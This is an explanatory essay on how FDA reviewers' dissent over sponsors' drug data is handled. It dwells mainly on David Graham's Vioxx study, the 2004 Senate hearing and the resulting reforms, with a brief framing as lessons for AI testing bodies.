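# Dissent by FDA Reviewers over Drug Sponsors' Data, and Its Lessons for AI Testing Bodies

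## How a reviewer's finding becomes an FDA decision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and what warnings those products must carry. Most of the evidence comes from the company developing the product, called the sponsor, which designs and pays for the trials, collects the results and sends them to the FDA with its own analysis. Reviewers, who are scientists at the agency, check that analysis but do not repeat the trials. In *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, an official explained that clinical trials cost too much and that the FDA lacked the infrastructure to run them.

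FDA reviewers sometimes conclude that a product is more dangerous or less effective than its sponsor claims, and sometimes their managers approve it anyway or leave a warning off its label. Since 2025, appointed FDA leaders have also restricted or blocked products that reviewers wanted to approve. Bodies that test AI models have reason to study both kinds of dispute, because they too examine a company's product, often before release and with the company's cooperation. Whether a reviewer's finding changes anything depends largely on who else has to read it and who has the power to sign the decision.

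The FDA divides reviews among its centers. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles most drugs, the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines and gene therapies, and the Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) handles medical devices. A new drug's path through CDER is the usual model of the review process.

### From the sponsor's data to a decision

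When an application arrives, managers assign a review team. FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* describes each member's job. A medical officer reviews all the clinical studies. A statistician compares how the sponsor ran each trial with the plan it wrote beforehand, and reanalyzes the safety and effectiveness data. Toxicologists review the animal studies, clinical pharmacologists examine how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and chemists and microbiologists check how the company makes it. A project manager manages the schedule and communicates with the sponsor.

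Much of this work is reanalysis of the sponsor's data. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a page from an FDA handbook, gives typical examples: a medical reviewer may test whether the drug works in a subgroup that the sponsor did not examine, or may disagree with the sponsor about which patients belong in the analysis and rerun it with different ones. The choice of patients matters because leaving out people who quit the drug early can make it look safer than it is. A reviewer who gets a different answer from the sponsor's will usually ask the statistician to check it.

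The review team works to target dates for decisions, which the FDA commits to under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the law that also requires sponsors to pay fees. Under the FDA's *Good Review Management Principles and Practices for PDUFA Products* (2005), staff decide within 60 days whether an application is complete enough to review, meet to compare findings by the end of the fifth month, and finish their reviews by the end of the eighth. For a priority drug, the last two deadlines move up to the third and fifth months. A reviewer who finds a problem late therefore raises it when colleagues are already negotiating the label.

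Each reviewer writes a review that ends in a recommendation. Under the 2005 FDA guidance, the review's conclusions are the reviewer's own opinion, but the review becomes final only when a team leader has read and signed it, which gives the team leader some influence over an unwelcome review. In CDER, the team leader adds a short review with a separate recommendation. In CBER, the supervisor must write one only if he or she disagrees. The division director, a physician who runs the unit for one group of diseases, then writes a summary that gives the basis for the decision and explains how the staff resolved their disagreements. If the decision belongs to the office director, who oversees several divisions, the office director writes a further summary.

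Officials at each of these levels can overrule a finding, but it remains on record. Under FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), CDER's current policy on internal disagreement, staff enter their views in the administrative file, the internal record on which the decision must be based. The decision-maker adds a memo explaining how they considered any differences of opinion. After approving a new drug, the FDA publishes some of these documents in what it calls the approval package.

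CDER also used to produce a separate review for each discipline. *The Integrated Assessment of Marketing Applications (IAMA)* (Hearns-Stewart, 2022) describes a newer template that merges these into a single review with one discussion of each main issue. By April 2022, 19 of 26 review divisions had begun to use it. The FDA itself recorded a worry about groupthink, and the template lets reviewers who disagree with the summary or the final decision attach their own reviews. This puts more of the burden on dissenters, who would have written a separate review anyway under the older system.

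During the review, the division may take the application to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses the evidence in public and votes on questions from the FDA. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. Divisions are most likely to convene a committee when a drug is the first in its class or when its safety or effectiveness is in serious doubt.

If the FDA will not approve an application in its present form, it ends the process by sending the sponsor a complete response letter. According to the FDA's *Good Review Management Principles and Practices for New Drug Applications* (2018), this letter contains the information the sponsor needs to correct the deficiencies. The refusal is not necessarily permanent, because the sponsor can come back with more data. Older cases refer instead to "approvable" or "not approvable" letters, which CDER sent until 2008, according to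 Quality Digest's *Process Revision for Drug Response Applications* (2008).

For serious or life-threatening illnesses, the FDA can also grant accelerated approval based on a measure it thinks is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, such as a change in a blood test. It requires the sponsor to run or finish a later trial to confirm the benefit. If that trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

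### Who signs

The power to approve a drug formally belongs to the FDA commissioner, who delegates it. In FDA's *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026), effective March 30, 2026, then commissioner Marty Makary authorized office directors and more senior officials in CDER to approve any new drug. Division directors may approve most drugs that do not contain a new molecular entity, roughly an active ingredient that the FDA has not approved before. The official who holds this power for a given decision is called the signatory authority. The signatory may consult others, including a council of senior CDER staff. Under a policy that the FDA (2026) revised in July, the council can recommend whether to approve an application.

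In CBER, too, the office director normally signs the approval of a new vaccine or gene therapy. Under an older CBER *Manual of Standard Operating Procedures and Policies*, the office director signed gene therapy approvals, while two officials one level down jointly signed the complete response letters that declined approval.

The center director ranks above the office director, and the commissioner, whom the president appoints, ranks above the center director. Either may become involved when a disagreement goes to formal appeal. Otherwise, commissioners long stayed out of decisions about single products. Robert Califf, commissioner under President Biden, said that career civil servants traditionally made 99.95% of these decisions, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots*. The figure is surely rhetorical, but career officials did have the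 authority to sign decisions, as well as the expertise and knowledge of the file to make them.

Califf rightly called this a "tradition", because the officials who sign decisions use authority that the commissioner has delegated to them. Senior officials could override a review team's recommendation even under the old custom. FDA officials told CBS News that the head of CBER had occasionally intervened in vaccine decisions, but that it was virtually unprecedented for a commissioner or the commissioner's political appointees to do so.

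In 2025 Vinay Prasad, whom the Trump administration had put in charge of CBER, broke with the custom by overriding career reviewers to narrow the approvals of two COVID-19 vaccines. BioCentury's *Former Acting CDER director overruled career scientists* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Davis, CDER's acting director, wrote that his predecessor had repeatedly overruled career staff to stop a drug's approval. The agency's top leadership has also been unstable. Makary resigned in May 2026, and his successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective December 4. Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner would follow him, which makes her the third person to lead the agency in a year.

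### The office that approves and the office that monitors

Trials before approval are often too small to reveal rare side effects and too short to reveal ones that develop slowly. They also tend to leave out patients who have other illnesses or take other medicines. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after they go on sale, and for decades it gave much of this work to different staff from those who had approved the drugs.

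When GAO examined the FDA's Office of New Drugs and Office of Drug Safety in 2006, the first had 715 staff and the second had 106. The Office of New Drugs judged drug applications and decided what to do when an approved drug turned out to cause harm. The Office of Drug Safety acted as its consultant. Pharmacists and epidemiologists in the safety office analyzed reports of side effects and patterns of drug use for the Office of New Drugs, usually at its request. The safety office's main monitoring division completed roughly 600 of these analyses in fiscal year 2004, and started only 7% of them on its own initiative.

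The director of the approval office told GAO that his medical staff could weigh a drug's dangers together with the disease, the drug's benefits and the other treatments available. The safety staff looked mainly at harm across the population. This was an argument for keeping the decision in one office, because someone has to weigh harms against benefits. A drug that injures a few patients may still be worth having if the disease is bad enough. But the officials who did the weighing were often judging whether their own approval had been a mistake.

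The safety office also had few ways to make its views heard. Some of its staff told GAO that their analyses fell into a "black hole", and the approval office's director conceded that his staff probably did not explain why they had rejected a recommendation. The safety office did not keep a list of its recommendations. When its reviewers called in 2002 for the withdrawal of the arthritis drug Arava, the responsible division director objected that giving such advice was not their job. The approval office also set the agenda for nearly all the advisory committees, and in 2003 it did not let the safety reviewers present their Arava analysis to one of them.

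Even when the FDA accepted a reviewer's recommendation, it often had to negotiate with the sponsor to carry it out. At that time the agency could withdraw a drug's approval, but it had no explicit authority to order most lesser steps, such as a new warning. Sponsors voluntarily removed all ten of the drugs that left the market for safety reasons between 2000 and early 2006.

The safety office later became the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) uses that name and still recounts concerns about the office's role. At least on paper, the office is no longer only a consultant, because the 2026 delegation lists its directors among the officials who may act on applications and on approved drugs. They may do so only "for drugs under their jurisdiction", a phrase that the FDA does not define there.

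### What reviewers and managers disagree about

Most of the disputes involve a few statistical terms, illustrated here with an invented trial. Suppose 1,000 patients take a new painkiller for a year and another 1,000 take a placebo. Twenty people in the painkiller group and ten in the placebo group have a heart attack.

The absolute risk of a heart attack is 2% with the drug and 1% without it, a difference of one percentage point, or one extra heart attack for every 100 people who take the drug. The relative risk is 2% divided by 1%, or 2, so the drug appears to double the risk. Both descriptions are correct, but they can give very different impressions. If only one in 100,000 untreated people had a heart attack, a relative risk of 2 would mean one extra heart attack for every 100,000 people who take the drug.

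Chance may also have produced some or all of the difference. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. A standard approximation for the relative risk works with logarithms:

ln 2 ± 1.96 × √(1/20 − 1/1,000 + 1/10 − 1/1,000)

This gives a range of −0.06 to 1.45, or 0.94 to 4.25 after conversion back from logarithms. The range includes a relative risk of 1, which would mean no effect, so by the usual convention the result is not statistically significant. The range also includes a fourfold increase. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the range would narrow to between 1.58 and 2.54, and few people would still attribute the difference to chance.

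Reviewers and managers may disagree about the data themselves, such as whether all twenty patients really had heart attacks and whether the drug caused them. If a second reviewer decides that five of the twenty had something else, the relative risk drops from 2 to 1.5. In the dispute over Arava, for example, the safety reviewers believed that the drug was causing serious liver damage, while the approval division argued that some of their cases did not meet the definition of acute liver failure and that in others they had wrongly blamed the drug. Better records or a new trial can sometimes settle such disagreements.

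They may instead accept every number and disagree about the standard of proof. Given a range of 0.94 to 4.25, one reviewer will say that the trial has not shown harm. Another will say that a probable doubling of heart attacks is reason enough to warn patients without waiting years for a larger trial. Much depends on who has the burden of proof. Before approval, the sponsor must show that its drug is safe and effective, so doubt counts against the drug. Once the drug is on sale, the safety reviewer in practice has to convince others, so the same doubt favors the drug.

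Finally, people who agree on the risk and on the strength of the evidence may disagree about what action to take. By 1997 the heartburn drug Propulsid carried a boxed warning, the most serious kind, about its effects on the heart. GAO found that some staff in both the approval and the safety offices wanted to propose withdrawing the drug. The FDA changed the label again instead. A later study found that a 1998 label change had not significantly reduced the share of users who should never have received the drug.

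In practice these disagreements overlap. In March 2004 safety reviewers recommended a boxed warning for the painkiller Bextra after estimating that its risk of serious skin reactions was 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs. The approval division did not at first agree that the risk warranted one, but it asked for another comparison and accepted the warning about five months later. The FDA had no established criteria for deciding which safety action to take, or when, and officials said they relied on case-by-case judgment. GAO thought such criteria might have shortened disputes like this one.

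## Rofecoxib: David Graham's study and Senate testimony, 2000–2005

Bextra belongs to a family of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. In 2004, while FDA staff were arguing about its skin reactions, a much larger dispute was building over another drug in the family, rofecoxib, which Merck had sold as Vioxx since 1999. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so the argument for taking it was that it was safer.

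David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, came to believe that Vioxx had caused tens of thousands of heart attacks. Much of what the public knows about his dispute with his managers comes from a Senate Finance Committee hearing on November 18, 2004, published as *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). The witnesses included Graham; Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx; and Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive. Two outside physicians, Bruce Psaty and Gurkipal Singh, criticized both the company and the agency.

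### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Merck's scientists had worried about Vioxx's effects on the heart well before the FDA approved it. Blocking COX-1 makes platelets less likely to clump, which is how aspirin helps prevent heart attacks. In November 1996 they predicted that patients on Vioxx would have more heart attacks than patients on older painkillers, because Vioxx would lack this protection. By April 1998 they also had evidence of a more direct danger. COX-2 inhibitors reduce the body's production of prostacyclin, which keeps platelets from clumping.

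Maria Villalba, the FDA's medical reviewer, looked for the effect in Merck's application. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event (0.74%), against 1 of 412 on placebo (0.24%). One more event in the placebo group would have halved the ratio between the two rates. Villalba wrote that a larger database would be needed to settle the question, and the FDA approved the drug in May 1999 without one. Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that finding no evidence of a risk among 5,000 patients was "pretty reassuring".

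It should not have been very reassuring. Only 752 patients had taken either of the usual doses, 12.5 or 25 milligrams a day, for a year or more. If 8 people in 1,000 have a heart attack each year, about 6 of these patients would have had one without the drug, and about 12 if the drug doubled the risk. Chance could easily have hidden a difference of that size.

The larger database came from VIGOR, a trial Merck started in January 1999 to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Merck assigned 4,047 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the usual maximum for long-term use, and 4,029 to naproxen. It excluded people who took aspirin or had recently had heart trouble. Patients stayed in the trial for eight months on average.

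Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach or bowel events than patients on naproxen, 2.1 against 4.5 per 100 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year), but more heart attacks, 0.74 against 0.15, a relative risk of almost 5. Psaty calculated that treating 1,000 such patients with Vioxx for a year would prevent 24 stomach events, about eight of them severe, and cause six heart attacks.

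VIGOR had no placebo group because Merck considered it unethical to leave people with rheumatoid arthritis in pain for months. The trial therefore could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck chose the second explanation. Gilmartin pointed out that naproxen taken twice a day affects platelets much as aspirin does. He also pointed out that two trials of Vioxx against placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems had found no difference in heart attacks and strokes.

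The explanation was reasonable up to a point, but to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks (1 − 0.15/0.74). Merck's own scientists had estimated that aspirin prevented 25% to 30%. If naproxen, like aspirin, prevented a quarter of heart attacks, the naproxen patients would have had 0.20 heart attacks per 100 person-years without treatment (0.15/0.75). The rate on Vioxx would still have been 3.7 times as high.

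### The FDA's reviewers and the 2002 label

In a memo of February 1, 2001, Shari Targum, a cardiologist at the FDA, concluded that Vioxx patients had a higher risk of clotting events, especially heart attacks, than naproxen patients. According to Singh's testimony, the FDA's reviewers rejected the idea that naproxen alone could explain the difference and pointed to similar results in other studies. One of these, study 090, had tested only 12.5 milligrams of Vioxx a day. Graham later testified that it found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks.

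The FDA published Targum's review for an advisory committee meeting that month, and outside scientists could use it. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) used company submissions to the FDA in their analysis of the heart risks of COX-2 inhibitors. In September 2001 the FDA's advertising division warned Merck about a press release that claimed a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" for Vioxx. The division called the claim "simply incomprehensible" in view of the VIGOR results.

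Patients and most doctors, however, relied on the label, which did not change until April 11, 2002. The FDA had received the VIGOR results 22 months earlier. Kweder conceded that such a change normally takes "several months, at the most", and said the agency had been collecting more data from Merck. The agency also had to negotiate the wording with the company.

The new label reported the heart attacks in VIGOR and advised against long-term use of 50 milligrams. But it put the information under "Precautions", a less prominent heading than "Warnings". Singh testified that Targum had recommended a warning. Kweder remembered a less specific recommendation, to put the information on the label and study the question further. She also said that the distinction between the two headings, which the FDA was about to merge, was unhelpful.

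The label also reported the reassuring heart data from the Alzheimer's trials. Singh noted that it did not mention that almost twice as many patients in those trials had died on Vioxx as on placebo. Graham said the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

### The Kaiser Permanente study

VIGOR had tested a dose that only about one in six prescriptions called for. Graham was worried about the 25-milligram dose that most people took. If it also caused heart attacks, even a small increase in risk would injure many people, because millions were taking the drug and heart attacks are already common.

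In 2001 Graham began working with Kaiser Permanente, a health plan with more than six million members in California, and the FDA paid part of the cost. Graham, Campen, Hui and colleagues (2005) described the finished study in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*. They used the plan's records to identify 1,394,764 adults who had filled a prescription for a painkiller of the same general type as rofecoxib between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 8,143 had been admitted with a heart attack or had died suddenly of heart disease. For each of these cases, they randomly selected up to four controls of the same age, sex and region who had not had either by the date of the case's event. They then compared which painkillers the cases and controls had been taking.

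This design, a nested case-control study, is quicker and cheaper than a trial, but doctors had chosen who got which drug. If they gave Vioxx to sicker patients, the drug would look dangerous even if harmless. The researchers adjusted for earlier heart disease, heart medicines and other differences. They also telephoned a sample of controls to ask about smoking, aspirin and family history, which the records did not cover well. They found no important differences in these between users of different painkillers.

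The main comparison was with celecoxib, the most common alternative, which Pfizer sold as Celebrex. Ten cases and eight controls were taking more than 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day, or 1.25 cases per control. For Celebrex there were 126 cases and 491 controls, or 0.26 cases per control. The first ratio is almost five times the second. After adjustment, the published estimate was 3.58 (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 10.11) for doses above 25 milligrams and 1.47 (0.99 to 2.17) for doses of 25 milligrams or less. Graham had given these estimates as 3.7 and 1.5 in his internal report of September 2004, and he quoted those earlier figures at the hearing.

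The high-dose result was thus based on 18 people, and would have been weak evidence if VIGOR had not already found much the same thing. The low-dose result was new, but it depended partly on using Celebrex users as the comparison group. They had somewhat fewer heart attacks than people who had stopped taking painkillers at least two months before. Compared with those former users, low-dose Vioxx users had only a 23% higher risk, which chance could explain. Pink Sheet (2004), a trade publication, had reported similar figures from the first version of the study.

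Kweder fairly pointed out at the hearing that the risk with low-dose Vioxx was close to that with the usual doses of naproxen. The published study put the naproxen risk at 14% above that of former users. That figure also counted against Merck's explanation of VIGOR, because it gave no sign that naproxen protected the heart.

### August and September 2004

On August 11, 2004, Graham sent his supervisors a draft poster for a conference in Bordeaux. In it he concluded that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx and patients should not take it. Graham testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and in effect threatened to stop him from presenting the study if he refused (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, 2004).

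In e-mails that became public, John Jenkins, who directed the Office of New Drugs, called Graham's conclusion "pretty strong language since, to my knowledge, FDA is not contemplating such a warning", as quoted in KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. He proposed writing that the risk "should be considered by prescribers when making individual treatment decisions". Another manager wanted Merck to hear of the results before the public did, so that it could prepare for media attention. California Healthline's *FDA Officials Delayed, Discounted Study on Safety Risks of Vioxx* reported that supervisors also thought the results "too preliminary" and suggested that Graham first send them to a journal or present them alongside an alternative FDA opinion.

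Kweder gave a milder account in her written statement. Scientists in both offices had asked about the study's design and statistics, which the poster did not explain. They also questioned whether the data justified telling people never to use the high dose, since the label already advised against using it for more than five days. Graham then, she wrote, "chose to revise his conclusions voluntarily".

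Some of this was ordinary scientific criticism, and a manager is entitled to ask whether 18 patients can support the word "never". Jenkins's objection was different because it rested on whether the FDA was planning a warning, which had no bearing on whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. An agency that makes its scientists' conclusions fit its current labels will have trouble finding out that a label is wrong. "Voluntarily" also seems the wrong word. Graham told the senators that he softened the conclusion because he thought the data would otherwise never "see the light of day", and that he had telephoned four colleagues around the country to check that the new wording did not compromise his message.

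The revised abstract did not use Jenkins's wording either. Its conclusion was still that the evidence "cast serious doubt on the safety of rofecoxib" at high doses. Graham presented the poster in late August with a disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect FDA policy, and reporters covered it. At about the same time, the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. On September 22, managers from both offices met Graham and complained that his full report was not finished, although they had agreed to a September 30 deadline. By his account, one manager from his own office called the study "a scientific rumor".

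Two days later Merck learned the results of APPROVe, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. The company had given 25 milligrams a day to 1,287 people and a placebo to 1,299. People on Vioxx had 1.08 heart attacks or strokes per 100 person-years, against 0.48 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.25 (confidence interval 1.24 to 4.08). Because the control group took a placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference this time. Merck told the FDA on September 28 that it would withdraw the drug, and announced the withdrawal on September 30.

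Gilmartin testified that Graham's study had played no part in the decision. Graham was studying whether the usual dose of Vioxx caused heart attacks, but he had not known that APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial that could answer the question, existed. Neither had the colleague in the safety office who was responsible for monitoring Vioxx. Graham supposed that the Office of New Drugs had known about it.

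Graham submitted his report on the day of the withdrawal. *Drug Recalls*, an encyclopedia entry, reprints parts of it. In one passage, he wrote that "prior to today" he had believed the FDA should end high-dose use and that doctors and patients should avoid the lower dose as well. This position was stronger than the one on his poster. The FDA put the report on its website on November 2, after The Wall Street Journal had published parts of the study, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*.

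### How many heart attacks?

The report estimated that Vioxx had caused 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. At the hearing sixteen days later, Graham called this "extremely conservative" and gave a range of 88,000 to 139,000. He compared the toll to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years, but acknowledged in his written testimony that most people survive a heart attack and few survive a plane crash.

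Both estimates come from the same kind of calculation:

excess cases = person-years on the drug × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

The background rate is how often such people would have had a heart attack without Vioxx. Subtracting 1 from the relative risk leaves only the risk the drug added.

For the higher range, Graham and his colleagues started from 106.7 million US prescriptions between 1999 and September 2004, 17.6% of them for the high dose. They took a relative risk of 5 for the high dose from VIGOR and 2 for the usual dose from APPROVe. The average excess relative risk is therefore 0.176 × 4 + 0.824 × 1, or about 1.53. For the background rate, they used two values from other studies of painkiller users: 7.9 per 1,000 person-years in CLASS, a trial of Celebrex, and 12.4 in TennCare, Tennessee's health program for people with low incomes.

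Graham and his colleagues did not publish the number of person-years, but their totals imply about 7.3 million, or 25 days of treatment per prescription. The lower background rate then gives 7,300,000 × 0.0079 × 1.53, or about 88,000 excess cases, and the higher rate gives about 138,000.

The lower estimate covered 92.8 million prescriptions between 1999 and 2003, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). Graham told the senators that only the higher range was independent of the Kaiser data. The table therefore uses Kaiser's relative risks of 3.7 and 1.5, and the rate of 3.5 cases per 1,000 person-years in the Kaiser population as a whole. It assumes the same 25 days per prescription and the same share of high-dose use throughout.

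| | Kaiser figures (reconstruction) | Trial risks, lower background rate | Trial risks, higher background rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 92.8 million | 106.7 million | 106.7 million |
| Person-years | 6.4 million | 7.3 million | 7.3 million |
| Background rate per 1,000 person-years | 3.5 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| Average excess relative risk | 0.89 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Excess cases | about 20,000 | about 88,000 | about 138,000 |

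The reconstruction falls somewhat short of 27,785, which would require a background rate of nearly 5 per 1,000. The trials' higher relative risks multiply the estimate by 1.7, the longer period by 1.15, and the higher background rate by between 2.2 and 3.5. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the background risk of heart attack they assume for the typical Vioxx patient, which has little to do with the drug.

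Kweder objected that "these are not real deaths" and that the figures came from a model with many assumptions. She also noted that equal proportions of patients had died in the two arms of VIGOR. Deaths in an eight-month trial of relatively healthy patients are weak evidence about five years of national use, but she was right about the assumptions. The relative risk of 5 came from a comparison with naproxen, so any protective effect of naproxen would inflate it. The relative risk of 2 came from APPROVe, in which the two groups' risks diverged only after 18 months, but the calculation applied it from the first day of treatment. Graham and his colleagues replied that APPROVe was too small and might have missed earlier harm, and that patients in their own study had taken Vioxx for less than four months on average before their heart attacks.

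The published range also understates the uncertainty, because it varies the background rate but treats the relative risks as exact. If the true relative risk at the usual dose were 1.24, the bottom of the confidence interval for heart attacks and strokes in APPROVe, the usual dose would account for about 11,000 excess cases at the lower background rate instead of 48,000. Even 11,000 would be a disaster. If the relative risk were at the top of the interval, the number would be far higher than Graham's. He gave the senators a more defensible summary than the range when he said that he did not know the exact number, but that it was closer to 100,000 than to 10,000.

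### Did the FDA demand 95% certainty?

Graham's most general charge was that the FDA applied the wrong standard of proof to drug safety. He said the agency wants to be 95% certain that a drug works before approving it, which protects patients from useless drugs, but then treats the drug as safe until someone is 95% certain that it is not. He compared this to leaving an umbrella at home when the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain. He also said that if a pistol had 100 chambers and 90 of them held bullets, CDER would declare the gun unloaded.

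This claim is statistically wrong. A result is significant at the 5% level when, if the drug had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large no more than 5% of the time. That does not make it 95% certain that the drug causes harm, because the probability of harm also depends on how plausible the harm was beforehand.

Suppose reviewers investigate 100 suspected side effects, of which 20 are real, and use a looser 10% test that detects half of the real ones. The test will flag 10 real side effects and, by chance, 8 of the 80 false ones. Only 10 of the 18 flagged side effects, or 56%, are real, whereas Graham's pistol analogy implies 90%. If 80 of the 100 suspected side effects were real, the same test would flag 40 real ones and 2 false ones, and 95% of those flagged would be real.

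The correction supports Graham's case on Vioxx. By 2004 there was a biological mechanism, a large high-dose trial and several worrying smaller studies. His low-dose finding fell just short of significance, with a confidence interval that began at 0.99, but given this other evidence it deserved much more belief than it would have alone.

His underlying complaint is also still valid, because the certainty needed to act depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a drug causes the harm, *H* the harm that stopping its use would prevent if it does, and *B* the benefit that patients would lose either way. Stopping is worthwhile if *p* × *H* > *B*, that is, if *p* > *B*/*H*. Requiring 95% certainty makes sense only if the benefit is almost as large as the suspected harm.

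According to Psaty's figures from VIGOR, high-dose Vioxx caused six heart attacks for every eight severe stomach events it prevented. If a heart attack is three times as bad as a severe stomach event, *B*/*H* is 8/18, and a 44% chance that the heart attacks are real would justify stopping. Singh testified that an older painkiller combined with a stomach-protecting drug was almost as safe for the stomach, which would lower the threshold. A warning would need even less certainty, since patients who did well on the drug could keep taking it. Kweder put more weight on the benefit. She said that Vioxx was the only drug of its kind with a clearly proven advantage for the stomach, and that people were forgetting this.

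It is less clear that the FDA followed a 95% rule. GAO found that the agency had no established criteria for safety actions. The heart attack result in VIGOR was statistically significant by any usual test, so excessive statistical caution cannot explain why the FDA took 22 months to add a precaution. Graham's charge better fits the FDA's handling of the usual dose, where managers waited for a placebo-controlled trial. He also cited the asthma drug Serevent, which the FDA had approved even though a British trial pointed, with what he called 90% certainty, to more deaths from asthma.

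Psaty argued more carefully than Graham that a lack of evidence about a drug does not show that it is safe. He thought Merck had designed its trials to find benefits to the stomach and had avoided investigating effects on the heart. If so, Merck benefited from not looking for heart risks, because the standard for proving harm was high.

### What happened to Graham

The evening before the hearing, acting commissioner Lester Crawford issued comments about Graham, and the next day journalists reported that the FDA had called him a maverick who did not follow agency protocols. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the committee, described this as an apparent attempt to intimidate a witness. He added that on November 9 Crawford had asked Graham to consider helping with an internal drug safety program, and that Graham's immediate supervisor had called his paper "an excellent study".

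Graham had also turned to the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that represents whistleblowers. The group said anonymous callers had tried to discredit him, and that it had concluded the callers were FDA managers.

A second conflict concerned The Lancet, the British medical journal, which had accepted the study after peer review. FDA employees needed clearance to publish, and Graham's managers had not given it. Steven Galson, CDER's acting director, was in contact with the journal's editor, Richard Horton, and according to Graham said the clearance policy was ambiguous. One version gave managers two weeks to review a paper, and another let the author publish with a disclaimer. When Graham asked whether any rule prevented him from submitting the paper, a manager replied only by asking him to hold off.

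The Lancet had planned to publish the study on November 17, the day before the hearing, according to HealthDay's *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease*. It appeared in late January 2005. In the meantime, the researchers had corrected how they applied their criteria for including patients, which removed 56 cases and 1,300 controls. The managers' wish for more review therefore had some basis, though the correction barely changed the results. Graham told HealthDay that the FDA had spent months "battering and maligning and threatening" him, and that publication vindicated work its officials had called "junk science".

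Graham kept his job and later challenged the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. A senator's questions and a national scandal protected him in a way few reviewers can count on. He told the Senate committee that his treatment was typical and compared it to that of Andrew Mosholder. Managers had kept Mosholder's review of antidepressants in children from an advisory committee. When asked whom an employee could complain to, Graham mentioned the FDA's ombudsman and said that nobody realistically expected help from that office.

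The senators also pressed him to name other drugs that worried him. He listed Meridia for weight loss, Crestor for cholesterol, Accutane for acne, Bextra and Serevent. Kweder saw no reason to worry more about these five than about other drugs. The list proved better than Kweder allowed, though not entirely right. Bextra left the market in April 2005 and Meridia in 2010, both partly because of heart risks, while Crestor remains in wide use.

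### The votes of 2005 and the law of 2007

In February 2005 two FDA advisory committees met jointly for three days to consider the whole family of COX-2 inhibitors. A briefing document on Vioxx, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), still summarized the trials against naproxen separately from those against placebo and other painkillers. The members agreed that all three COX-2 inhibitors sold in the United States raised the risk of heart trouble. But they voted to allow sales of all three: Celebrex by 31 to 1, Bextra by 17 to 13 with two abstentions, and Vioxx by 17 to 15. The New York Times then reported that ten of the 32 voters had ties to the manufacturers, and that without them the votes on Bextra and Vioxx would have gone the other way.

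The committees accepted Graham's view of the risk, but a narrow majority rejected his view of what to do about it. Merck never brought Vioxx back to the market. In April the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra and told the makers of Celebrex and the older prescription painkillers to add boxed warnings about heart risks.

Almost every critic at the hearing wanted an independent drug safety office. Graham argued that the Office of New Drugs regarded a drug it had approved as its own child. Kweder defended the existing system, but when pressed she said she had no objection to an independent office. Two weeks before the hearing, the FDA had announced its own plan, which included a pilot procedure for differing professional opinions and a study of the drug safety system by the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health. Graham told the senators not to expect anything meaningful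 from the study, because earlier reviews had all started from the question of how to make the safety staff fit in.

He was too pessimistic. The Institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), found an unhealthy relationship between the two offices and called for much stronger legal powers. It recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval, but it did not propose separating the safety staff from CDER.

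Congress addressed much of this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The FDA can now order a sponsor to run a safety study after approval or to change a drug's label on a fixed timetable, and it can fine companies that do not comply. It can also make a drug's sale conditional on a plan for managing its risks, which may include special training for prescribers. The act required the agency to build a system for detecting side effects in the health records of at least 100 million people, so that a study like Graham's would no longer depend on a scientist's arrangement with a single health plan.

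These powers deal directly with the 22 months of negotiation over the Vioxx label. The act also addressed Graham's trouble with The Lancet by letting FDA employees submit a manuscript with a disclaimer if managers do not rule on it within 30 days. It did not give the safety office the independence Graham had asked for, so a safety reviewer who wanted the FDA to use its new powers still had to persuade other officials in CDER.

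## Antidepressants in children and telithromycin: findings withheld from advisory committees, 2003–2007

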